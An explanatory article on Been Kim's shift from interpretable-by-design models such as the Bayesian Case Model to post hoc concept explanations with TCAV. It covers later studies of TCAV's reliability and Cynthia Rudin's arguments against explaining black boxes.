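# Been Kim's move from interpretable-by-design models to post hoc concept explanations

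## 2014 to 2016: models built to be understood

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a machine learning model does and why. One approach is to build an inherently interpretable model, one whose path from input to output a person can follow. The usual example is a short decision tree, in which anyone can trace a case from the top question down to the answer. The other approach is to train whatever model works best and then produce a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that leaves the model unchanged. People mostly want post hoc explanations for black boxes, models whose workings are too complex for a person to follow or are kept secret by their owners.

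*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022), a taxonomy of Bayesian models, counts intrinsic interpretability as a merit of the model itself. It attributes post hoc interpretability to a separate tool, which may be just a simpler model standing in for the original. That simpler model can be wrong about the original. Much of the later argument about post hoc methods is about faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

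Computer scientist Been Kim began her career at MIT building inherently interpretable models, partly with Cynthia Rudin, who later argued against explaining black boxes at all. At Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, Kim turned to post hoc explanation. Her work there includes TCAV, which tests whether a trained network is sensitive to a concept people can name, such as "striped".

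### The Bayesian Case Model

Kim took her doctorate in MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department under Julie Shah. Rudin sat on the thesis committee and had taught the first course Kim took as a doctoral student, on machine learning. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration* (2015), Kim credits Rudin's passion for practical problems with having "inspired my own work on interpretable models". The thesis is about decisions with serious consequences, such as those in emergency response and medicine, where Kim held that experts will not adopt a system if they cannot see how it works.

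Kim distinguished three familiar types of interpretable model: linear classifiers that use only a few features, decision trees and decision lists, and models that reason from cases. She chose the third type because psychologists had found that people also reason from cases. For example, experienced firefighters match a new fire to a typical one they remember and do what worked then.

Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) first presented the result, the Bayesian Case Model (BCM), at the NIPS conference in 2014. BCM sorts data into clusters without labels. It describes each cluster by a prototype (a real example from the data) and a subspace (the handful of features that matter for that cluster). BCM includes the subspace because a good example need not resemble a new case in every way. For example, someone who shares your taste in horror films is a useful guide to horror films even if you disagree about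 cartoons.

BCM is a generative model, which means that its authors wrote down a story of how the data could have arisen and then worked backwards from the real data. The story goes like this, for a number of clusters fixed in advance:

1. For each cluster, pick one observation from the dataset at random as the prototype.
2. For each feature in each cluster, toss a biased coin to decide whether the feature belongs to the subspace.
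3. For each feature in each cluster, draw a set of probabilities for the values the feature can take. If the feature is in the subspace, tilt them towards the prototype's value.
4. For each observation, draw a set of weights over the clusters.
5. For each feature of that observation, choose a cluster according to those weights, then draw the feature's value from that cluster's probabilities.

An observation therefore combines features from several typical cases. For example, a moviegoer's profile might include the horror films of the typical horror fan and the action films of the typical action fan.

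The tilt in step 3 comes from a weight *g* for each possible value *v* of a feature:

*g*(*v*) = *λ*(1 + *c*) if the feature is in the subspace and *v* is the prototype's value

*g*(*v*) = *λ* otherwise

Here *λ* and *c* are constants, which Kim and her co-authors set to 1 and 50 in their experiments. Suppose a colour feature can be red, blue or yellow, and the prototype is blue. If colour is in the subspace, blue gets a weight of 51 and the other two get 1 each. The weights go into a Dirichlet distribution, which draws sets of probabilities whose averages are proportional to the weights. So blue has an expected probability of 51/53, about 96%. If colour is outside the subspace, all three weights are 1 and each colour has an expected probability of 1/3. The total of the weights determines how much the drawn probabilities vary. With a total of 53 they stay close to their averages, while with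 a total of 3 they can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probabilities for an irrelevant feature can differ widely between clusters.

To work backwards, Kim and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, a procedure that starts from a random arrangement and redraws one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. When the sampler reassigns one feature of an observation, it is more likely to pick a cluster that already contains many of the observation's other features and in which the feature's value is common. The weight *g* is added to the count of how often that value occurs in the cluster, so a value that matches the prototype on a relevant feature starts with a lead of 50 imaginary observations. The sampler redraws prototypes, subspaces and cluster assignments together, so the clusters form around cases that can represent them. If they had clustered the data first and then looked for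 a good example of each cluster, the examples would have been post hoc.

On a set of recipes, the model found a chili cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its subspace. On handwritten digits, the subspaces often consisted of blank areas. For example, an empty patch on the left, where the loop of a 9 would go, helps define a 7.

### Did the prototypes help people?

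Kim and her co-authors tested BCM against latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used topic model that describes a cluster by how probable each feature is in it. Twenty-four people each saw only the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. Half of the questions showed the ingredients of each cluster's BCM prototype, and the other half showed LDA's top ingredients for each cluster, with the lists cut to the same length. Half the participants began with BCM and half with LDA.

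Participants gave 384 answers, half with each method. They got 85.9% right with BCM's prototypes and 71.3% with LDA's lists, and took about the same time with both, 32 seconds a question on average. They showed no significant preference for either. Kim and her coauthors concluded that participants did not notice they were doing better with BCM, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them.

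However, the participants saw the prototypes without the subspaces, so the experiment did not test the marked features, the other half of BCM's explanation. It supports the claim that a whole, real recipe conveys a cluster better than a list of probable ingredients does.

With 70 samples of each handwritten digit, BCM reached a prediction accuracy of 0.77 (±0.03), about the same as LDA's on the full dataset (0.76 ± 0.017). Both are clustering models, so this is evidence that adding prototypes and subspaces to a clustering model does not lower accuracy much. The comparison does not show how BCM would perform against a model designed to classify digits.

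BCM cannot classify observations on its own, so Kim and her co-authors fed each observation's cluster weights into a separate classifier, a support vector machine. It was linear and therefore still fairly easy to inspect, but understanding the prototypes is not enough to understand the prediction. Rudin herself later co-wrote a sharper criticism. In *Bayesian Patchworks*, Moghaddass and Rudin (2018) write that the estimated weights are "not directly interpretable since the prototypes are not fixed". They seem to mean that the sampler can swap one prototype for another as it runs, so a weight of 0.6 on a cluster does not mean that a patient is 60% like some particular past patient. They were promoting a rival case-based model, but the objection does not depend on that model's merits. They also found BCM sensitive to its settings. On a heart disease dataset, its accuracy ranged from 63% to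 82% depending on the number of clusters and the spread of the weights, while plain logistic regression reached 82%.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, lists BCM among models that are interpretable by design. That description seems right for the clustering but only partly right for the classification.

### Letting users correct the model

Data can often be clustered in several equally good ways, and a user may prefer one of them. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015), an interactive version of BCM, lets people change the prototypes and subspaces directly. A user can make any example a prototype, or mark a feature as important or unimportant, and then says how confident they are. If they are "very confident", the program fixes the feature's status as the user set it. If they are only "somewhat confident" that a feature matters, the program raises the feature's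 prior probability of being in the subspace from its default of 0.8, but the sampler can still leave the feature out. In that case, the program displays a message that points out the conflict and invites the user to insist.

The user study had 24 participants and eight sets of coloured, patterned shapes, built so that several clusterings were equally likely. Participants first stated how they wanted to group the shapes, then rated how well BCM's clustering matched, edited it, and rated it again. Ratings rose significantly in all eight conditions (p < .001). An increase was expected, since BCM started with no information about what each person wanted and participants could rerun the clustering up to 50 times. The study does show that people could steer the model through examples and features, without adjusting its numerical settings.

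A pilot with three teachers of introductory Python shows more about how people use iBCM. The teachers grouped students' code submissions to write a grading rubric, and reported that they could give feedback on a larger share of the submissions with iBCM than with two static displays. But even a single outlier in a cluster confused them, and they wanted to work with the structure of the code instead of keywords.

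### Features that tell clusters apart

A prototype shows what a cluster is like, but researchers sometimes need to know how clusters differ. A doctor making a differential diagnosis, for example, needs to know what separates one group of patients from another. *Mind the Gap* (Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez, 2015) presents a model of the same name for this purpose, designed for data in which every feature is either present or absent.

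The model first merges features into groups joined by "and" or "or", such as "salt or pepper or cream". It then identifies the important groups by how their probabilities of being present vary across clusters, using a different criterion from the usual one of high variance. The model draws these probabilities from a distribution with one peak if the group is unimportant, and with two peaks, one low and one high, if it is important. An important group is therefore common in some clusters, rare in others and seldom in between. A wide single peak would also give high variance, but it would include many middling values that don't separate the clusters cleanly. Experts in several fields had told the researchers that they looked for a clean gap.

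Among the 147 ingredients in 56 recipes, the model found three important groups. One of them, basic spices such as salt and pepper, distinguished punch from pasta, chili and brownies. In the records of 184 patients with autism spectrum disorder, the model reduced 58 diagnoses to nine groups. Kim and colleagues were then working on models that were interpretable by design, and they stressed that a user could read these groups off the model "without any ad-hoc post-hoc analysis".

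There was little evidence that people found the model in *Mind the Gap* readable. In the reviews NIPS published, one reviewer called the evaluation of interpretability "very weak" because Kim and her co-authors had simply argued that the features they found were sensible. They replied that they were collecting feedback from domain experts, and the published version describes a pilot with three of them. All three found the raw data impossible to summarise in five minutes, even with only about 20 features. One strictly preferred the new model to the alternatives, another was content with both it and a standard clustering method, and one worried that it "may lose some information".

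### Prototypes and criticisms

After MIT, Kim became a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, with an affiliated post at the University of Washington, according to the notice for a talk she gave there in October 2015. Her main work between MIT and Google was MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo presented in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016). They argued that prototypes alone mislead because people over-generalise from typical examples. MMD-critic therefore also selects "criticisms", which are examples from the data that the prototypes represent badly.

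The method needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. Wittawat Jitkrittum (2017) sets out the steps in slides on the paper. The algorithm looks for the set of prototypes with the highest score, which is twice their average similarity to the whole dataset minus their average similarity to one another. This favors typical examples and penalizes near-duplicates. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm adds one prototype at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this provably reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. For the criticisms, the algorithm picks the remaining examples whose average similarity to the data differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes, with an extra term to keep the criticisms varied. Among photographs of two breeds of dog,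 the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes.

The paper also defines a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, a definition Kim could apply to any kind of model. In a pilot study based on this definition, participants assigned animal photographs to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with a random sample of the same size and 56% with all the images. They were fastest with prototypes alone, taking about a minute per question.

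Only four people took part, though, and the standard deviation for prototypes alone was 41 points, so the advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance. (The slides from Kim and colleagues' talk give the number of participants as three.) In the 2016 NIPS reviews, one reviewer noted that participants might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another noted that Kim and her colleagues had not compared MMD-critic with any method for finding outliers, which are similar to criticisms.

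MMD-critic summarises a dataset and need not involve a predictive model, so it is not clearly either an interpretable model or a post hoc explanation. In the dog experiment, however, the kernel compared photographs by their activations, the 2,048 numbers that a layer of an already trained neural network had output for each one. Kim and her co-authors also listed evaluating machine learning models as future work, using kernels derived from the model under study. Prototypes and criticisms chosen that way would describe how a trained model represents the data, even if nobody had built the model to be understood. Kim was at Google Brain by the time Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) gave a tutorial on the field, *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

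## 2017 to 2018: TCAV and the questioning of trained networks

In MMD-critic, Kim and her co-authors used a trained network's activations to compare photographs of dogs, but at Google Brain she used activations to study the network itself. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a post hoc method for measuring whether a concept such as "striped" pushes a network towards an answer such as "zebra". The concept does not have to be one of the labels the network learned.

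A common way to explain an image classifier was to use a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels to which a prediction is said to be most sensitive. Each map covers a single image, so anyone who wants to know how a classifier identifies zebras in general has to look through many maps. Users also cannot choose which concept a map is about. Kim and colleagues wanted a single number relating a concept chosen by the user to a whole class.

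### From examples to a score

TCAV has six steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. If the layer has *m* neurons, each photograph becomes a point in a space with *m* dimensions.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points with a flat boundary.
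4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
5. For each input of the class under study, such as each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's score for that class changes as the activations move along the CAV. This rate is the directional derivative.
6. Count the share of inputs for which the rate is positive. This is the TCAV score.

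The formula for step 5 is:

*S*(*x*) = lim<sub>*ε*→0</sub> [*h*(*f*(*x*) + *εv*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / *ε* = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations for input *x*, and *v* is the CAV. The function *h* is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into the logit, the raw score for the class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

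The formula for step 6 is:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), and there are five zebra photographs:

| Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity *S*(*x*) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 | −0.2 | No |
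| (0, 2) | 0 + 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 | 1.0 | Yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. The score depends only on their signs, so it would still be 0.8 if the third photograph had a sensitivity of −20, even though the average sensitivity would then be strongly negative. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a measure could include size, but they valued the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

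Kim simplified the TCAV score in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. In her example, a doctor collects about 20 images of "fused glands" to examine a cancer classifier, and she described the score as answering "how much does the probability of a positive prediction for cancer increase?" A score of 0.8 actually means that a small step towards "fused glands" raises the cancer score for 80% of the cancer images. Every one of those increases could be tiny, though her description makes 0.8 sound like a large increase.

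### Ruling out meaningless vectors

A linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of pictures, including two random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differed significantly from 0.5, the score for a direction with no consistent effect, and halved the usual significance threshold to reduce false positives.

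Kim told Quanta Magazine that the test rejects a concept vector if it has the same effect as a random one. Later researchers make that comparison directly. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained random CAVs on pairs of random image sets and compared their scores with the concept's, usually over 30 runs. The random CAVs often averaged very close to 0.5, so comparing the concept's scores with 0.5 instead should mostly give the same result.

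The test is fairly easy to pass. If scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5, although a difference that small would hardly matter in practice. The repeated runs also change only the random photographs, so they do not show whether another person's collection of striped things would give the same result. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point to earlier evidence that it may not.

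### Zebras, dumbbells and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogleNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. In many experiments they replaced the random photographs with examples of other concepts, so the CAV for "striped" separated stripes from dots and meshes. Like *Mind the Gap*, this approach shows the user what distinguishes one thing from its alternatives.

As expected, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. In one layer "dotted" also scored highly for zebras, but it failed the significance test. For dumbbells, the researchers collected 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered most. Other researchers had found something similar earlier, when they generated an image of what a neuron responded to and got an arm holding a dumbbell. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained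 the networks to recognise gender.

The apron result is the most useful of these because it could alert a developer to a bias, though it does not show how often the bias leads to a wrong answer. The results for zebras and fire engines are weaker evidence for the method because people already believed them and had no independent record of what the networks used.

### A test with captions

To get closer to such a record, Kim and colleagues wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they inferred that the network had been using the picture.

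For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption, and the TCAV scores for the picture were high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV scores rose too. Kim and her co-authors called the networks' measured reliance on the picture or caption an "approximated ground truth", which is fair because a network that can classify images without captions may still use captions when they are present.

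They also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. Fifty online workers each completed six tasks about one network, covering three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network and how confident they felt. Workers correctly identified which of the two was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

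This is good evidence that those maps were a poor way to answer that question. But the workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study does not show that people would have done better with TCAV.

### Where the network and the doctors differed

Kim and colleagues also studied a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. At level 4, the signs doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one.

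At level 1, the results sometimes differed from doctors' rules of thumb. A type of aneurysm that the researchers labelled HMA scored fairly highly, although it indicates a more severe grade. This fitted the network's known fault of often grading level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

TCAV therefore suggested a specific cause for a known error. The researchers did not change the network to see whether the error became less common, so the cause remained a hypothesis.

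### Examples in a new role

In both periods of Kim's work, people express ideas through examples. Kim and colleagues cited BCM as evidence that examples help both experts and non-experts work with machine learning models. But in BCM the examples are part of the model, and replacing a prototype in iBCM changes the clustering. With TCAV, the examples can come from outside the training data, and replacing them changes the question being asked but not the network.

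Kim saw this freedom as an advantage. She told Quanta Magazine that a doctor who treats diabetic retinopathy was excited by TCAV because the doctor already had many hypotheses to test. But users can test only the concepts they think of. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) warn in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* that users may ask about some concepts and neglect others, which biases the analysis towards what they already expect.

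TCAV also introduces a new source of error, because a CAV is only an estimate of how a network represents a concept, and the estimate may be poor. Most later tests of TCAV examine this estimate or the score that depends on it.

### Do the scores repeat?

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how rerunning TCAV with new random examples changes its results. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as that number grew.

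They trace this mainly to TCAV's counting of signs. In the toy case above, a photograph with gradient (0.6, −0.8) would have a sensitivity of exactly 0, so any error in the CAV, however small, decides whether the photograph counts as positive. If a class has many such borderline inputs, their signs can flip together. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the scores from many runs, each with a modest number of random examples, much as Kim and her co-authors had done.

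In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace each yes-or-no vote in the score with Φ(*αS*(*x*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An input with a sensitivity near 0 then counts as about half a vote. With *α* = 1, the score in the toy case falls from 0.8 to about 0.69, because the photograph with a sensitivity of 0.1 no longer counts as a full vote. As *α* grows, the score approaches the original TCAV score. Under a simplified statistical model, they show that a suitable *α* lets one CAV trained on all the examples match the average of many runs, with no more variance. Researchers who use this score instead of the simple count therefore don't need repeated runs.

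Choosing a different layer can also change the result. Nicolson and colleagues proved that a CAV in one layer generally has no exact equivalent in a later one, because the steps between layers are not linear. They then measured how often this matters in a standard network trained on photographs and a smaller one trained on Elements, their artificial dataset of coloured, patterned shapes. Even splits between layers over whether a concept's influence was positive were rare, at 2.1% of cases for photographs and 5.5% for Elements, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 14% and 23% of cases respectively. They recommend testing several layers.

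TCAV is unsuitable for layers followed only by linear steps. The gradient at such a layer is the same for every input, so the derivative along a CAV has the same sign for every input, and the score from a single CAV must be exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues left these layers out.

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) combine the CAVs from different layers into one. For zebras in GoogleNet, the score for "dotted" averaged 0.46 across layers with a standard deviation of 0.22, which their method cut to 0.02. But they trained the method to reduce this variation, so the drop does not show that the new scores are more faithful. A simpler remedy, calculating the CAVs with a different estimator, may be enough in a network's final block. *E-TCAV* (2026) presents evidence from five datasets that scores then agree across the block's layers.

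### Concepts that occur together

More seriously, a CAV can represent something other than the concept it is labeled with. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities. Both are common in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions, and a test of one is partly a test of the other.

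Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, with a version of the Elements dataset in which only triangles could be red. The TCAV score of "red" for the class "striped triangles" became high, although colour was not part of the class's definition. They considered the score misleading because the network classified every striped triangle in the test images correctly, whatever its colour. That argument is not conclusive, because red guarantees a triangle in this dataset, so a network could use it as extra evidence without making mistakes.

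Erogullari and colleagues address the problem by training all the CAVs together, with a penalty for any pair that is not at right angles. (Concept whitening, which Rudin co-developed, builds this separation into the network.) The CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular and still separated the concepts nearly as well as before. The penalty makes the vectors differ, but the network may still treat two concepts as one.

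Plausible scores also provide little reassurance. Nicolson and colleagues tested a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found that irregular features of a lesion had high TCAV scores for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. Many of the scores were also consistent across layers. But with random images as counterexamples, the linear classifiers behind the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images that lacked the feature, but opposites such as regular and irregular blood vessels then had similar CAVs. The researchers concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful. The retinopathy results at level 4 therefore call for caution, because the main evidence for those scores was that they matched what doctors look for.

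In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept scores can wrongly indicate that a network relies on a concept. They trained a skin cancer network on images without a microscope lens artefact, then examined it using images in which the artefact was increasingly common among melanomas. Scores based on CAVs remained high, even though the network could not have learned to rely on the artefact. The researchers' own method, which estimates each concept's contribution while accounting for the others, gave the artefact less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers.

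The most direct test so far comes from Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 networks, each to detect one known skin feature, and balanced the training images so that the networks could not easily get the answer from other features. TCAV ranked the right feature first for 11 of the 16 networks. A rival method, which uses an image generator to vary a feature and records how the network's output changes, succeeded for all 16.

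TCAV found the right feature in 11 of 12 convolutional networks, the type that includes GoogleNet and Inception V3, but in none of the four vision transformers, a newer design. The rival method has weaknesses too. It failed an earlier test that the researchers had set for it, and varying one feature often altered others.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, from which it could learn nothing about the disease. TCAV's largest effect for this network was still 83% of the typical figure for genuine melanoma classifiers. The equivalent figure for the rival method was only 2%, but it rose to 47% once they adjusted for how little the shuffled network's output varied. TCAV scores need no such adjustment because they don't depend on the size of the output.

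## Kim's reasons for the change and Cynthia Rudin's objections

Users could read BCM's clusters directly from the model, whereas TCAV relies on estimates that can be wrong. Kim still gave several reasons for moving to post hoc methods, most of which concern the models people already have.

### Kim's reasons, 2017 to 2021

The TCAV paper by Kim and colleagues described two options: use only inherently interpretable models, or process an existing model to get insights from it. They cited BCM as an example of the first option and granted that this option is simpler because the explanation is part of the model. But they thought it "might be costly for users who already have a working high performance model", so they designed TCAV to work without retraining or changing the network. They also acknowledged that it is hard to ensure a post hoc explanation reflects what happens inside a complex model.

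In a 2019 interview, Quanta Magazine asked Kim why developers should not make systems interpretable from the beginning. She answered that people were already using black boxes for important purposes, and that "We have a lot of them at Google!" She said "good luck with that" to anyone hoping to persuade the owners to replace them. Her methods were for people who need to safely use a model they have been given and cannot change.

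She also argued that people can use a tool safely without fully understanding it. She would rather cut down a tree with a chainsaw, which she does not fully understand, than spend five hours with a handsaw, which she does. She thinks it is enough that she can learn from the chainsaw's manual how to avoid cutting her fingers. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer who knows the saw and its accidents can write the manual, while TCAV's users have to think of the hazards themselves. In Kim's example, doctors suspect that a cancer classifier is reacting to a bluish artefact in the images, so they test the concept "blue", and a high score reveals a fault. Kim said that the purpose of interpretability was to find such faults, not to create trust, since people are easily fooled into trusting things.

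Kim and Doshi-Velez added a technical reason in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (2021). They wrote that in computer vision, convolutional networks outperform other models by a big margin but remain hard to interpret. They also expanded on the difficulty of switching models, noting that a big company with years of accumulated code and expertise may have to work with the model it has. They argued that post hoc methods can also help outside agencies investigate a model, since many of these methods need only its inputs and outputs. TCAV, however, also needs the network's activations and gradients.

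Cost and existing code would be reasons to explain black boxes even if interpretable models were just as accurate. Only the claim about vision concerns what interpretable models can do.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that developers should build interpretable models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in 2019.

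Rudin called it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her main evidence concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past offences. On such data, she wrote, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

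She also offered a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. The Rashomon set for a dataset is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If this set contains many different models, some of them are probably simple enough to interpret, though finding one can be a hard computational problem.

CORELS, an algorithm Rudin helped develop, does this for rule lists. It looks for the list that minimises

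(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

With *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that is widely used in US courts and has more than 130 inputs.

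Rudin next questioned the faithfulness of explanations, arguing that if one matched a black box completely, people could use it instead of the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell when.

An explanation can predict a model's output well but misdescribe how the model works. In Rudin's datasets, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Someone could then wrongly conclude that the original model uses race too. Rudin thought the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

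Rudin also argued that some explanations leave out too much. She showed two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they looked essentially the same. A user could see which parts of the image the network relied on, but not how it used them.

Rudin also worried about how people use black boxes in practice. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and some may not know it is missing. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. With 130 entries and a 1% error rate per entry, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake if the errors were independent (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). An explanation doesn't fix such problems, and people troubleshooting the system then have a second model to check.

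Finally, Rudin argued that companies profit from secrecy. A firm that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy, and it does not suffer when a mistake keeps someone in prison. Rudin thought, from its documentation, that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it.

Rudin suggested two possible rules. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Developers of interpretable models could receive a lump sum instead of licence fees. Rudin acknowledged that this rule could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly. The second rule is weaker and would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

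These proposals are a reply of sorts to "good luck with that". Kim assumed that organisations would keep their black boxes, but Rudin wanted to change their incentives for doing so.

### How far the objections apply to TCAV

Rudin mostly used "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. TCAV instead calculates derivatives of the network itself, and these can be exactly right without reproducing the network. Her argument that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant therefore doesn't apply to TCAV.

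However, TCAV can produce an error like the one in her example about race. When two concepts tend to occur together, as beards and neckties do, TCAV can give a high score to one that the network does not use.

The charge of incompleteness is more damaging. A doctor cannot learn from a TCAV score how large the effect of a sign of disease is, how the sign interacts with others or what else the network relies on. The score also does not help the doctor adjust a prediction for something the network never saw, such as the patient's history. Rudin suggested replacing the word "explanations" with terms such as "summary statistics" or "trends", and the first of these accurately describes a TCAV score.

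For computer vision, Rudin pointed to networks her group had built with a layer of prototypes. Such a network might compare a bird's head and throat with those of sparrows in its training images, then add up the weighted similarities to choose a species. She reported that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, though harder to train. They are an answer to Kim and Doshi-Velez because they keep a convolutional network's strengths and base their decisions on examples, as BCM does with its clusters. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a user can see which parts it matched but not why it judged them similar.

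### Concept whitening

Rudin's group also built an alternative to methods like TCAV. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed changing one layer of a network so that each chosen concept has its own axis.

They argued that directions in an ordinary network may not separate concepts. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the examples of two concepts cluster around (10, 11) and (11, 10). Seen from the origin, both clusters lie in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the mean, (10.5, 10.5), puts the clusters in opposite directions. But if the neurons' activations tend to rise and fall together, the data form a long, thin cloud, and unrelated concepts can still point the same way.

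This example is less of a problem for TCAV than Chen and colleagues implied. TCAV takes its direction from a boundary between two groups, and a boundary would separate these two clusters well. But Chen and colleagues' broader objection does apply. Nobody trained the network to put a concept's examples on one side of a flat boundary, so there may be no good boundary to find. That might be why Nicolson and colleagues' classifiers did so poorly on medical concepts.

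Concept whitening transforms a layer's activations *z* as follows:

*z*′ = *Q*<sup>T</sup>*W*(*z* − *μ*)

First, subtract the mean activations *μ*. Next, multiply by *W*, a matrix chosen so that *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* = Σ<sup>−1</sup>, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. This is the whitening step. It gives every axis a variance of 1 and removes all correlation between axes. The cloud of data now has the same spread in every direction, so rotating it does not bring the correlations back. The matrix *Q* supplies the rotation. Training chooses *Q* to make the following sum as large as possible, while keeping the axes at right angles:

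(average position of concept 1's examples along axis 1) + (average position of concept 2's examples along axis 2) + …

The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, as with TCAV. During training, the network learns to classify its main images with *Q* fixed, and after every 20 batches the program adjusts *Q* using the concept examples.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. They took four trained networks, replaced one normalisation layer in each and trained for one more pass through the data. The share of images for which the network's first choice was correct hardly changed:

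| Network | Original (%) | With concept whitening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

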